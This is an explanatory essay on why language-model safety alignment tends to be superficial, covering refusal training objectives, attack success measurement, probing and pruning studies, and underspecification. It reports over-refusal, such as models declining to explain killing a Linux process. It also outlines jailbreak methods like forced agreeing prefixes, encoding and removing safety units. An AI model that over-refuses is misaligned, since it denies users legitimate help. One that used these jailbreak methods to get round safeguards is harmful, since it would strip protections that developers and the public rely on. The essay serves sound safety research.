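# Why the safety alignment of language models tends to be superficial, and whether the cause is a safety task left for them to infer

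## How language models are trained to refuse harmful requests

Safety alignment is training meant to stop a language model from giving harmful help or acting harmfully. Its most familiar result is the refusal, as when a chatbot declines to tell a user how to break into a house. Developers produce this behaviour mostly through refusal training, in which they show the model examples of harmful requests paired with refusals. The examples seldom include an explanation of why the request is harmful. The resulting refusals are often easy to get around, and many researchers call the alignment behind them superficial. In *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, Li and Kim (2025) attribute this weakness to training that leaves models to learn the safety task implicitly.

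### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the response is complete. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each of its tokens.

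In pretraining, developers train the model on a very large body of text by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large pretrained Llama model that received the opening words of a sentence about the US president in 2006. The model supplied the right name, then continued with text about governors, gambling law and calendar facts.

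Pretraining alone also does little to prevent harmful answers. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested pretrained and aligned versions of two small models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, on 330 harmful instructions. The pretrained versions produced harmful output for 68.6 and 85.4 percent of the instructions, respectively, and the versions aligned by Meta and Google did so for 0 and 2.1 percent. So the usual training works very well on plainly worded requests, at least for these models, and the criticism that it is superficial must concern something other than its performance on such requests.

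A pretrained model becomes an aligned one through further stages of training. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good responses. Then, in preference training, it learns from comparisons between responses, through either reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimization (DPO). *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Safety is a small part of the training data. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reproduces that data mix, supervised fine-tuning uses about 2.1 million examples and DPO uses about 150,000 comparison pairs. The safety dataset CoCoNot supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs.

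### What one refusal tells the model

Take the burglary request as the prompt $x$, and as the response $y$ the sentence "I cannot fulfill your request." If each word and the full stop count as one token, $y$ has six tokens. Supervised fine-tuning minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_1)-\dots-\log\pi_\theta(y_n\mid x,y_{<n})\Big]$$

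Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities it computes. $D$ is the set of training examples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. The response has $n$ tokens, where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model assigned it probability 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model assigned it 0.01.

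The sum covers only the response because, as Lambert explains, developers mask the prompt so that the model does not learn to predict what users write. The burglary request is still context for every prediction, but training on the six terms of the loss raises only the probability of "I" after this request, of "cannot" after this request and "I", and so on. None of the terms refers to burglary or harm, and the loss for a cake recipe has the same form.

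A model can still learn the property, because the training set also contains harmless requests with helpful answers, and the contrast shows which features of a prompt go with "I cannot". How well this works depends on the data. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which deals with safety training in many languages, keeps ordinary instructions in the training mix because the safety data would otherwise pair short task requests almost only with refusals. A model could then fit the data nearly as well by refusing short tasks as by refusing harmful ones.

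RLHF brings in a comparison. A labeller sees two answers to the burglary request, say the refusal and a working guide, and marks the refusal as better. Developers then train a second network, the reward model $r_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$, to give the better answer a higher score. Its loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$, where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In the last step the language model writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the parameters towards higher scores:

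$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. The distance is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another:

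$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical, and swapping them generally changes its value. Suppose a response can start only with "I" or "Sure". If $P$ gives "I" a probability of 0.9 and $Q$ gives it 0.1, the divergence is about 1.76. If $Q$ instead gives "I" a probability of 0.85, the divergence is about 0.01.

The labeller may have had a precise reason for preferring the refusal, but the comparison records only which of the two answers was preferred, and the language model receives a single number for each whole response. The reward model may well learn to track harm, but it too has to infer this from the comparisons.

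DPO gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can rewrite the RLHF objective so that the language model itself plays the part of the reward model. Write $\rho_\theta(y)$ for the probability that $\pi_\theta$ gives to a response $y$ after the prompt $x$, divided by the probability that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives to it. The loss is then:

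$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_w)-\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The other symbols mean the same as above, except that $D$ now holds triples of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. At the start $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. With $\beta=0.1$, making the refusal four times as probable and the burglary guide a quarter as probable lowers the loss to about 0.56. Each update pushes towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one, and pushes harder on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios. In practice, Lambert notes, both probabilities often fall, with the rejected one falling further, and it isn't clear where the freed probability goes.

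For the burglary request, DPO trains the model to prefer the refusal to the guide. The two responses differ in harm, length, tone and first word, and the loss does not specify which difference matters. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, the pairs come from the model's own output. The model answers each harmful prompt several times, and a prompt yields a pair if the answers include both a natural refusal and an unsafe completion. This makes the two responses more alike in style, which should help, but the pair still doesn't state what was wrong with the request. Some methods do provide this information by having the model reason over a written safety specification before it refuses, which *AlphaAlign* (2025) distinguishes from training on direct refusals.

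### How researchers measure success

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, break it into its parts: a set of harmful prompts, a method that transforms them, the system under test, and a judge that marks each response 1 for success or 0 for failure. The rate is the average of these marks. Some researchers use the term only for tests with a deliberate attack, and use "harmfulness rate" when the request is unaltered.

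An attack of this kind is called a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks reword the request in an unusual style, as role-play or with persuasive framing. Others encode it or translate it into a language that is rare in the training data. Still others add a string of text optimised by a computer search, or force the response to begin with words of agreement. Attackers with access to the model itself can also change its sampling settings, fine-tune it or edit its parameters. Many of the rewordings presumably work because they are unlike the examples used in training, or out-of-distribution.

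The weak point of attack success rate as a measure is the judge that decides which responses count as successes. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success*, ran eight evaluators from the literature on identical outputs from two older models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under an optimised-string attack, one of the authors counted 4.2 percent of responses as successes for the first model and 5.0 percent for the second, while the evaluators' figures ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent. One classifier rated Llama-2 as more vulnerable. Another rated Llama-3 as more vulnerable, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The cutoff also affects the result. With the same scores on a five-point scale, counting 3 and above as a success gave a rate of 4.6 percent, and counting only 5 gave 1.3 percent.

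*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited language models acting as judges against 6,442 human-verified samples and found that, on average, they did only slightly better than chance in adversarial tests. By contrast, the best judge in the comparison by Wan and colleagues agreed well with the human labels, but those labels came from one person and covered one attack, and judges may do worse on more unusual outputs. Large differences seem more reliable, since all eight evaluators scored a second attack, which edits the model's internals, 58 to 91 percentage points above the optimised string. A fall in attack success from 60 to 5 percent is therefore probably real whichever judge is used, while a fall from 5 to 3 percent may be due to the judge. The number of attempts also needs checking, because drawing many responses and keeping the most harmful does not measure the same thing as drawing one.

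A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Lambert recalls an early chat model that, when asked how to kill a Linux process (a routine way to stop a program), declined to give advice on harming processes "or any other living being". Lambert says these failures have become less common, and attributes them more to the developers' choice of data and to deployment settings such as the system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see) than to RLHF as a method.

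### Looking inside the network

Attack success and over-refusal describe a model's behavior. To study what produces that behavior, researchers examine the model's hidden states. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents each token as a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, called the token's hidden state. This vector also carries information about earlier tokens, so the hidden state of the last token in a request can reflect the whole request.

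A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states to test what information can be read from them. Researchers run harmful and harmless requests through the model, record a vector $h$ for each, and fit a rule such as $Wh+b$, learning the weights $W$ and the offset $b$ while leaving the model unchanged. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla et al., 2026) trains a separate probe for each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. If a probe sorts new requests correctly, that part of the model carries information that separates harmful from harmless requests, in a form that is easy to read.

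Even if a probe can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, the model may not use that information when it produces its response. The probe may also be detecting a difference in topic or vocabulary between the two sets of requests rather than harm. For a stronger test, researchers switch off a component or alter the hidden state and see whether the refusals change.

### Three meanings of "superficial"

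Writers on safety alignment use the word "superficial" for at least three different faults, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others.

Alignment is shallow in position when it mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. Researchers can test for this by computing, at each token of a harmful answer, the KL divergence between the predictions of the aligned model and those of the pretrained model it was built from. Qi and colleagues found that the divergence was largest over the opening tokens.

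A refusal is cue-based when the model reacts to surface features of the request, such as its wording, rather than to the harm that answering would do. This is what Hu and colleagues mean by "shallow refusal heuristics". We would expect such a model to answer a dangerous request phrased in unfamiliar words, and to refuse a harmless one that contains an alarming word, as with the Linux process.

The last fault is that safety behaviour depends on few components of the network. Hu and colleagues cite work that traces it to particular layers and neurons. Wan and colleagues tested an edit that removes a single direction from the model's hidden states, and the evaluators judged most of the resulting responses to be harmful. Someone with access to the parameters can therefore undo the alignment easily. The result is little evidence of how well the model told harmful requests from harmless ones before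 the edit, since a model that did this well could still depend on a single direction to act on its judgement.

A model can also have one of these faults without another. It might assess every request correctly and still be shallow in position, if the assessment affects only how the response begins. Another model might refuse based on keywords alone but maintain the refusal through the last token. Of the three faults, cue-based refusal is the most relevant to Li and Kim's claim, because a model that never learned to judge requests would have little besides cues to rely on.

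## The argument that alignment leaves the safety task for the model to infer

A refusal example shows a model how to respond to a request but not what was wrong with it. Li and Kim build their explanation of superficial alignment on this omission. Set out as premises, their argument runs:

1. Refusal training shows the model refusals without supervising the judgement behind them.
2. A model needs that judgement in order to refuse well.
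3. The model learns the judgement only implicitly, as a by-product of learning to produce the right responses.
4. Other objectives, such as a preferred tone or style, dilute the safety signal that the model picks up this way.
5. The boundary between complying and refusing is therefore unclear when the model meets an adversarial prompt.

The model must judge whether to refuse a request, and why. This is an implicit safety task because the training examples depend on that judgement but neither label nor explain it. Li and Kim call it a "safety-related reasoning task" and criticise developers for assuming that a model will learn it without being told to.

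Premise 1 largely describes the training objectives, none of which has a term for harm. Li and Kim add that a preference pair can rank one response as safer than another without labelling either "unsafe". Premise 2 depends on what "well" means. If every future request resembled the training examples, a model could refuse the right ones by matching words, without any judgement. It needs judgement for out-of-distribution requests, which include most jailbreaks.

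Premise 3 needs further support to count as a criticism, because implicit learning can work well. Language models learn to write grammatical English even though nobody labels the subject of each sentence in their pretraining data. The argument therefore needs a reason why implicit learning works worse for safety, which Li and Kim give in premise 4. The same preference data teaches a model to be safe, polite and well organised, and the model may fail to pick out the safety part.

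Another possible reason, which Li and Kim do not stress, is that the training examples fit several different rules for refusing, only one of which the developers intended. This underspecification would cause trouble even if safety were the only objective. Developers could correct dilution by giving safety more weight, because the model has learned roughly the right judgement but too weakly. With underspecification, the model may have learned the wrong judgement, and giving more weight to the same examples would only reinforce it.

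### From a hypothesis about style to a hypothesis about safety

The word "superficial" was first used in this debate as a favourable description. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, with no reinforcement learning. Human raters judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues took this as strong support for their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which of the formats it has learned to use in conversation. If the hypothesis is right, alignment could require little data and training.

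Safety was a side issue in that work. Thirteen of the training prompts were toxic or malicious to some degree, and the team wrote full or partial refusals to these, with explanations. The model responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when that intent was implicit. The training refusals included reasons, so a lack of reasons cannot explain the failures, but having only thirteen examples easily could.

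Critics, Lambert among them, objected that many tasks need a good deal of further training before performance levels off. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, trace much of the dispute to undefined terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". They propose to measure how much information one has to add to a model to make it good at a task. For a task $T$ and a target score $\delta$, the complexity given a model with parameters $\theta$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target with access to the model:

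$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta)=\min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

Here $P$ is a program, $P_\theta$ is that program with access to the model's parameters, and the score is its average performance over the task's inputs. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would need a very long program without a model need only a short one with a pretrained model. No one can compute the exact minimum length, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, and found that programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of these tasks.

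None of those tasks was about safety, but the definition helps to distinguish how little alignment adds to the pretrained model from how poor the resulting judgement is, since "superficial" can mean either. Let $T$ be the task of sorting requests into those to fulfil and those to refuse. If a short program is enough for $T$, alignment has little to add to the pretrained model, but the resulting judgement could still be excellent. The length of the program also depends on which requests $T$ contains. For plainly worded requests, a short program might be a list of alarming words, while disguised requests would require a more sophisticated method. Superficiality in the sense of *LIMA* is therefore not evidence of the faults that safety researchers now call superficial.

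Alignment may not be entirely superficial, either. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) presents a method for separating superficial knowledge from the rest of what alignment teaches. The superficial part was large, but the rest included reasoning and the use of context. Judging an unfamiliar request seems to involve both.

Li and Kim's *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (preprint October 2024, ICLR 2026) narrowed the idea to safety. They start from the problem that the original hypothesis is hard to test. When a model fails at a maths problem, an observer cannot easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has it and presents it badly. Safety is simpler in this respect, because a model that can carry out a malicious request must already have the knowledge and reasoning ability to do so. Whatever safety alignment adds to such a model must therefore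 be something other than knowledge or reasoning ability.

According to the hypothesis, safety alignment adds a simple refusal mechanism, with a few stock phrasings to choose from, and the correct "reasoning direction". Li and Kim define this direction as "the model's inclination to either fulfill or refuse a user request" on grounds of safety, and they interpret the choice as an implicit binary classification task. Their evidence comes from probing the hidden states of aligned and unaligned models and from pruning parts of the network. They describe the probing results as necessary but not sufficient for the hypothesis.

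The definition is hard to satisfy because it requires the inclination to refuse to be based on safety. A model that refuses whenever it reads the word "kill" has a measurable inclination to refuse, but that inclination is not based on safety. Showing that aligned models lean towards refusing harmful prompts therefore does not establish that they classify requests by harm.

Li and Kim also changed their assessment of implicit learning between the two papers. In 2024 it was almost reassuring. They argued that the classification is simple, so a small number of components should be enough for it, and that safety alignment "should not be complicated". In 2025 they attributed the weakness to the same task being implicit. The positions are compatible within their scopes, since the 2024 hypothesis describes behaviour under direct requests, which aligned models generally refuse, and the 2025 argument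 concerns adversarial ones. The 2024 work therefore gives little support to the step from "implicit" to "weak", which depends on dilution instead.

The 2025 paper extends the argument to jailbreaks. In their slides for it, Li and Kim summarize the background in two claims: current models perform the classification implicitly, and they cannot maintain safety at each step of a response. Suppose an attacker asks how to break into a house and forces the response to open with "Sure, here is how". A model that judges the request only once, before its first word, has missed its chance to refuse. Li and Kim propose that the model should re-evaluate the request and the text so far before each new token, and choose its reasoning direction again. They named this the Robust Safety Alignment Hypothesis in 2025. Despite its name, it is a design requirement, so the way to test it is to build a model that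 meets it. Li and Kim did this by adding a special classification token.

Ordinary aligned models may be closer to this than the argument implies. Chat models mark the start of the assistant's turn with special tokens, and *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the hidden states at these tokens carry a strong safety signal. Inserting the same tokens at any point in a harmful response triggers the signal again and can halt the response. If this holds generally, aligned models have already learned to judge safety and only lack a trigger for using that judgement mid-response. This supports Li and Kim's call for repeated evaluation, but it is also evidence against the idea that refusal training failed to teach the judgement.

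### Similar diagnoses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024), which describes the method used to align its o-series reasoning models, attributes both jailbreaks and over-refusal to two causes. Models have to respond instantly, with no time to reason through difficult cases, and they must "infer desired behavior indirectly" from large sets of labelled examples instead of learning the safety standards in plain language. In effect, they have to reverse engineer the standards, which uses data inefficiently and produces poor decision boundaries. Models trained with constitutional AI also have to infer the standards, even though these are written down, because one model grades responses against the written principles and the model in training learns only from the resulting labels.

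OpenAI's explanation agrees with Li and Kim on premises 1, 3 and 5, the part of the argument closest to a plain description of the training. It has no counterpart to premise 4, because OpenAI does not blame competition from tone or style. It blames a lack of time, which Li and Kim do not.

Li, Wichers and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) hypothesize in *Model Spec Midtraining* that demonstration data "underspecifies the intended generalization", especially when the aim is to teach complex principles. In their toy experiment, two models received identical training on preferences between cheeses but ended up with different values, because they had earlier read different documents explaining the preferences. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, likewise concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that training on demonstrations of good behaviour is "often insufficient". Both teams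 were mainly worried about AI agents that blackmail people or sabotage work, so their claim covers more than refusals. Because the claim is about ambiguity in the training data, it would hold even if nothing diluted the safety signal.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), a position paper, goes further, arguing that if the user's intent and authority are absent from the input, no training on inputs and outputs can make an agent's actions safe, and the agent can learn only "a surface correlate". An instruction to delete an account, for example, may be worded identically whether it comes from the owner or an intruder. Adding a safety label or an explanation to the training example would not tell the agent who is asking when it is in use, so it would need some other way to find out. The problem is less severe for requests to a chatbot, because the text often reveals the harm, though a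 question about locks could come from a burglar or a locksmith.

### A toy example of underspecified training

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave a general definition of the problem. Let $f$ be a predictor that maps an input $X$ to an answer, let $Y$ be the correct answer, and let $\ell$ be the loss. The risk of $f$ is its average loss over the distribution $\mathcal{P}$ from which the training data comes:

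$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{P}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim \mathcal{P}}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many predictors with about the same risk. This is harmless if those predictors also make the same predictions on other data. If they don't, the procedure may return one that its developers would not have wanted, because it cannot distinguish between them.

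Suppose a model is trained on four requests, two paired with refusals and two with helpful answers, and could learn either of two rules. Under the keyword rule, it refuses any request that contains the word "kill". Under the harm rule, it refuses any request where an answer would help someone cause harm. The last two rows of the table are requests that the model sees only after training.

| Request | Correct response | Keyword rule | Harm rule |
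|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill my neighbour? | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| How do I kill my rival's dog? | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| How do I bake a cake? | Help | Help | Help |
| How do I mend a bicycle? | Help | Help | Help |
| How do I kill a Linux process? (new) | Help | Refuse | Help |
| How do I make my neighbour's brakes fail? (new) | Refuse | Help | Refuse |

For simplicity, suppose that each response is a single choice between refusing and helping, and that under either rule the model gives its choice a probability of 0.99. The loss on each of the four training requests is then $-\log 0.99$, or about 0.01, under both rules, so the average training loss does not favour either rule. On each of the new requests, the loss is still about 0.01 under the harm rule, but it is about 4.6 under the keyword rule, which gives the correct response a probability of only 0.01. The keyword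 rule leads to an over-refusal on one new request and harmful help on the other.

A developer who notices the Linux error can add that request to the training set with a helpful answer. The average loss under the keyword rule then rises to about 0.93, and training will move the model away from that rule. But the model may move to a different rule, such as refusing when "kill" appears in a request that is not about computers. This rule fits all five examples and still lets the model help with the brakes. Each added contrast eliminates some wrong rules, and a large and varied dataset may well eliminate most of them, but this is slower than stating the intended rule in a sentence.

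Safety labels would not resolve the ambiguity either. If the developer marks the first two requests "unsafe" and the other two "safe", both rules predict the labels perfectly. Labels would distinguish the rules only if they came with new requests on which the rules disagree. They could still serve Li and Kim's purpose of protecting the safety signal from competition with style, because a label has its own term in the loss. A written reason contains more information than a label. It might state that the answer would help someone injure a person, which puts the relevant property into the training data. However, a model could still learn to attach a stock reason to a keyword.

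Models have made at least one of these errors on a large scale. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in vocabulary, and 200 harmful counterparts made by small edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". The largest Llama 2 chat model, running with its original system prompt, fully refused 38 percent of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 21.6 percent. Asked how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, it declined to advise on killing people, "whether in a video game or in real life". GPT-4 fully refused 6.4 percent of the harmless prompts and partly refused 2 percent. Röttger and colleagues concluded that the models often follow crude rules, such as refusing prompts that contain a word like "killing". They suspected that such words had appeared mostly in unsafe contexts in Llama 2's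 safety training, but could not check because Meta had not released the data.

These models date from 2023, and the errors have since become less common. The result is also limited as evidence for the toy example, for two reasons. First, removing the system prompt cut Llama 2's full refusals from 38 to 14 percent without changing its parameters, so a rule fixed in training cannot be the whole explanation. Second, the harmful prompts are small edits of the harmless ones and tend to keep the alarming vocabulary, so the test detects the Linux error well but the brakes error poorly. *LIMA*'s failures on implicit malice are closer to the brakes error, but they come from a handful of prompts.

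Cue-based refusals could also arise without underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with cases in which a misleading cue improves predictions on the training data, such as a skin lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. The same would happen if labellers sometimes rejected a response just because it contained an alarming word, since the best predictor of their choices would have to use that word. Researchers could test for the two causes by retraining a refusal-trained model several times, changing only the random seed. If the cue is truly predictive, the retrained models should make the same errors. If training is underspecified, they can have the same test accuracy but make different errors on unfamiliar data, as D'Amour and colleagues found in vision, medical and language tasks.

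We cannot tell from the example which rule a real model learns. The example's two rules start out equal, whereas a real model's pretraining has already included a great deal of text about murder, brakes and Linux. If the model represents harm as readily as it represents the word "kill", a few examples may be enough to tie refusals to harm. Qi and colleagues describe a separate fault, a shortcut in which training changes little beyond the opening of a response.

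### Two meanings of "safety reasoning"

Li and Kim trace unsafe behaviour to reasoning that models do not learn properly, and so does OpenAI, but they mean different things by "reasoning". For Li and Kim, safety reasoning is a yes-or-no classification that the network computes internally as it processes the request and the response so far, and it need not appear in the output. For OpenAI, it is a chain of thought that the model writes before its answer. *AlphaAlign* uses this second meaning and represents the output as $\mathbf{o}=(\mathbf{s},\mathbf{y})$, where $\mathbf{s}$ is the safety reasoning and $\mathbf{y}$ is the final answer.

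In an example from OpenAI, a user asks how to take payments that the police can't trace, and writes the request in ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along in the alphabet. The o1 model deciphers the request in its chain of thought, writes that the user is trying to trick it, checks the request against OpenAI's policy and refuses. A model that only classifies requests would have to detect the harm without deciphering the text first.

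If safety reasoning is classification, training the model directly on "safe" and "unsafe" labels should supply most of what alignment leaves out, even in models that never write out their reasoning. A probe should be able to detect the distinction in the hidden states, though with less certainty on adversarial prompts than on plain ones. Repeating the classification during the response should also help, because a harmful answer becomes easier to recognise as more of it appears.

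If safety reasoning is deliberation, labels should help much less, and the model needs reasoning supervision. This means training it on written reasoning about why to meet or refuse a request. The gains from this training should be largest on requests that take several steps to understand, like the one in cipher, and on borderline cases where a policy has exceptions. The gains should shrink when developers cut the reasoning short, and replacing the reasoning with a faulty version should change the answer.

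OpenAI lists "labeled examples" as part of the problem, meaning examples of good and bad responses from which a model has to work out the standard. Li and Kim recommend a label as the remedy, but they mean a tag that states the verdict, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. The tag is more direct than the examples, but it still doesn't give reasons for the verdict.

A classifier with two outputs also has no category for requests that the model should only partly fulfil. OpenAI distinguishes full compliance, refusal and "safe completion", in which the model presumably gives whatever help is harmless. Some of the refusals that Zhou and colleagues wrote for *LIMA* were also partial. Written reasoning can separate the acceptable part of a request from the rest.

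Both accounts can explain why jailbreaks work on models trained with bare refusals, so these jailbreaks don't show which account is right. The success of reasoning supervision would not refute Li and Kim either, because deliberation might help simply by turning a disguised request into a plain one, after which the model makes the same yes-or-no judgement as before. A better test would use the same training requests throughout and vary only whether they come with nothing, a label, or a reason. A further comparison, based on Anthropic's approach, would test models that learn the principles beforehand but write no reasoning when they answer. If these models did as well as those that deliberate, the lack of time that OpenAI describes would matter less than the lack of an explanation during training.

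## Whether refusal training teaches an implicit classification of requests

A model that classifies requests by harm and one that reacts to alarming words can give the same answers to every prompt on a benchmark, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out which kind refusal training produces. Li and Kim report a probing experiment and a pruning experiment in the 2026 version of *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*. The probing experiment compares hidden states to see whether a model leans towards refusing, and the pruning experiment removes small parts of the network to see which ones refusals depend on.

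### Which way a model leans

The opening words of a response affect the rest, so an aligned model may help if its response starts with "Here's how", and an unaligned one may refuse if its response starts with "Sorry". Li and Kim therefore prepared three versions of each harmful query: alone, followed by the start of a refusal, and followed by the start of a helpful answer. They reasoned that if a model is going to refuse, its hidden states for the query alone should be closer to those for the refusal version than to those for the helpful version.

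They measured closeness by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$d(u,v)=1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, so the distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Here $h_q$ is the hidden state for the query alone, $h_r$ for the query with the refusal, and $h_c$ for the query with the helpful answer. If the hypothesis is correct, an aligned model should have $d(h_q,h_r)<d(h_q,h_c)$ and an unaligned model should have the reverse.

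Public chat models are usually both helpful and safe, and pretrained models are neither, so comparing them would mix the effects of helpfulness and safety. Li and Kim avoided this by training their own pairs from Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They made each unaligned model by fine-tuning on the *LIMA* examples, leaving out the thirteen about safety, and made the aligned one by training that model further on a set of harmful instructions. For Llama 2, the further training cut the share of responses without a refusal phrase from 100 to 2.1 percent on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions. Scores on a test of ordinary helpfulness rose slightly.

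The distances matched the prediction over the first ten tokens of the response. The difference between the two distances was larger in the aligned model than in the unaligned one at every layer. It was large from the start in the aligned model but grew gradually over the first eight layers in the unaligned one. The measurements stop at ten tokens, though *Any-Depth Alignment* found that safety signals persist and grow stronger later in a response.

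Li and Kim call this evidence "necessary but not enough", because alignment may also cause subtler changes that their hypothesis leaves out. A more basic problem is that they probed only harmful queries, so a model that reacted to alarming words alone could have passed the test. The test would be more informative if it included harmless requests that sound dangerous, like those in *XSTest*, and dangerous requests that sound harmless. Being close to the refusal version may also show only that the model is about to write "Sorry", without showing why.

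### Removing the units that refusals depend on

To find the small part of the network that they expected to handle the classification, Li and Kim scored each unit, meaning a single neuron or channel, on a set of $N$ examples:

$$I_j=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(x_{n,j}-\bar{x}_j\big)^2\cdot\|w_j\|^2$$

Here $x_{n,j}$ is the activity of unit $j$ on example $n$, $\bar{x}_j$ is its average activity, and $w_j$ is the set of its outgoing weights. A unit scores high if its activity varies a lot and its outgoing weights are large. Li and Kim computed each unit's safety score from 420 harmful instructions paired with refusals, and its utility score from ordinary instructions and answers. They then removed the units whose safety score most exceeded their utility score.

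The table gives the results in percent. Utility is the average accuracy on six tests of reasoning and language understanding.

| Model | Units removed | Utility | Attack success with system prompt | Attack success without it | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | None | 58.3 | 3 | 18 | 10 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.3 | 56.9 | 19 | 84 | 66 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | 61.2 | 2 | 29 | 15.5 |
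| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.4 | 57.6 | 80 | 93 | 86.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | None | 66.2 | 12 | 17 | 14.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 2.0 | 63.3 | 34 | 91 | 62.5 |

Removing 1.3 percent of the units in Llama 2 raised the reported average attack success rate from 10 to 66 percent and reduced utility slightly. The 66 looks like an error, since the mean of 19 and 84 is 51.5, but the effect is large either way. The number of units removed does not explain it, because when Li and Kim removed 14.8 percent of the units, choosing ones that seemed redundant, the rate rose only from 3 to 6 percent with the system prompt and from 18 to 19 percent without it.

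Li and Kim's measure of attack success was crude. They used 100 prompts and counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success, even if it was nonsense or an unusually worded refusal. But utility fell only slightly, so widespread nonsense is unlikely, and the increases in attack success are probably too large for unusually worded refusals to explain.

The function of the removed units is less clear. All the safety examples paired a harmful instruction with a refusal, so a unit could score high because it detects harm or because it helps produce the words "I cannot". Removing either kind would stop refusals. The result therefore shows that refusals depend on few units, the third of the faults that writers call superficial, but it does not show that those units classify requests.

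Those few units are not enough to keep a model safe, either. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions often erodes refusals, so Li and Kim tested whether freezing selected units could prevent this. After ordinary fine-tuning, the share of Llama 2's responses that GPT-4 rated as most harmful rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful instructions. The share rose to only 7.2 percent when they froze the safety units and the top 6 percent of the units that serve both safety and utility. It still rose to 4.5 percent when they froze all the units in both groups, about 72 percent of the total. Freezing therefore helps, but the mechanism behind refusals seems to extend well beyond the 1.3 percent.

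### Harm and refusal as separate signals

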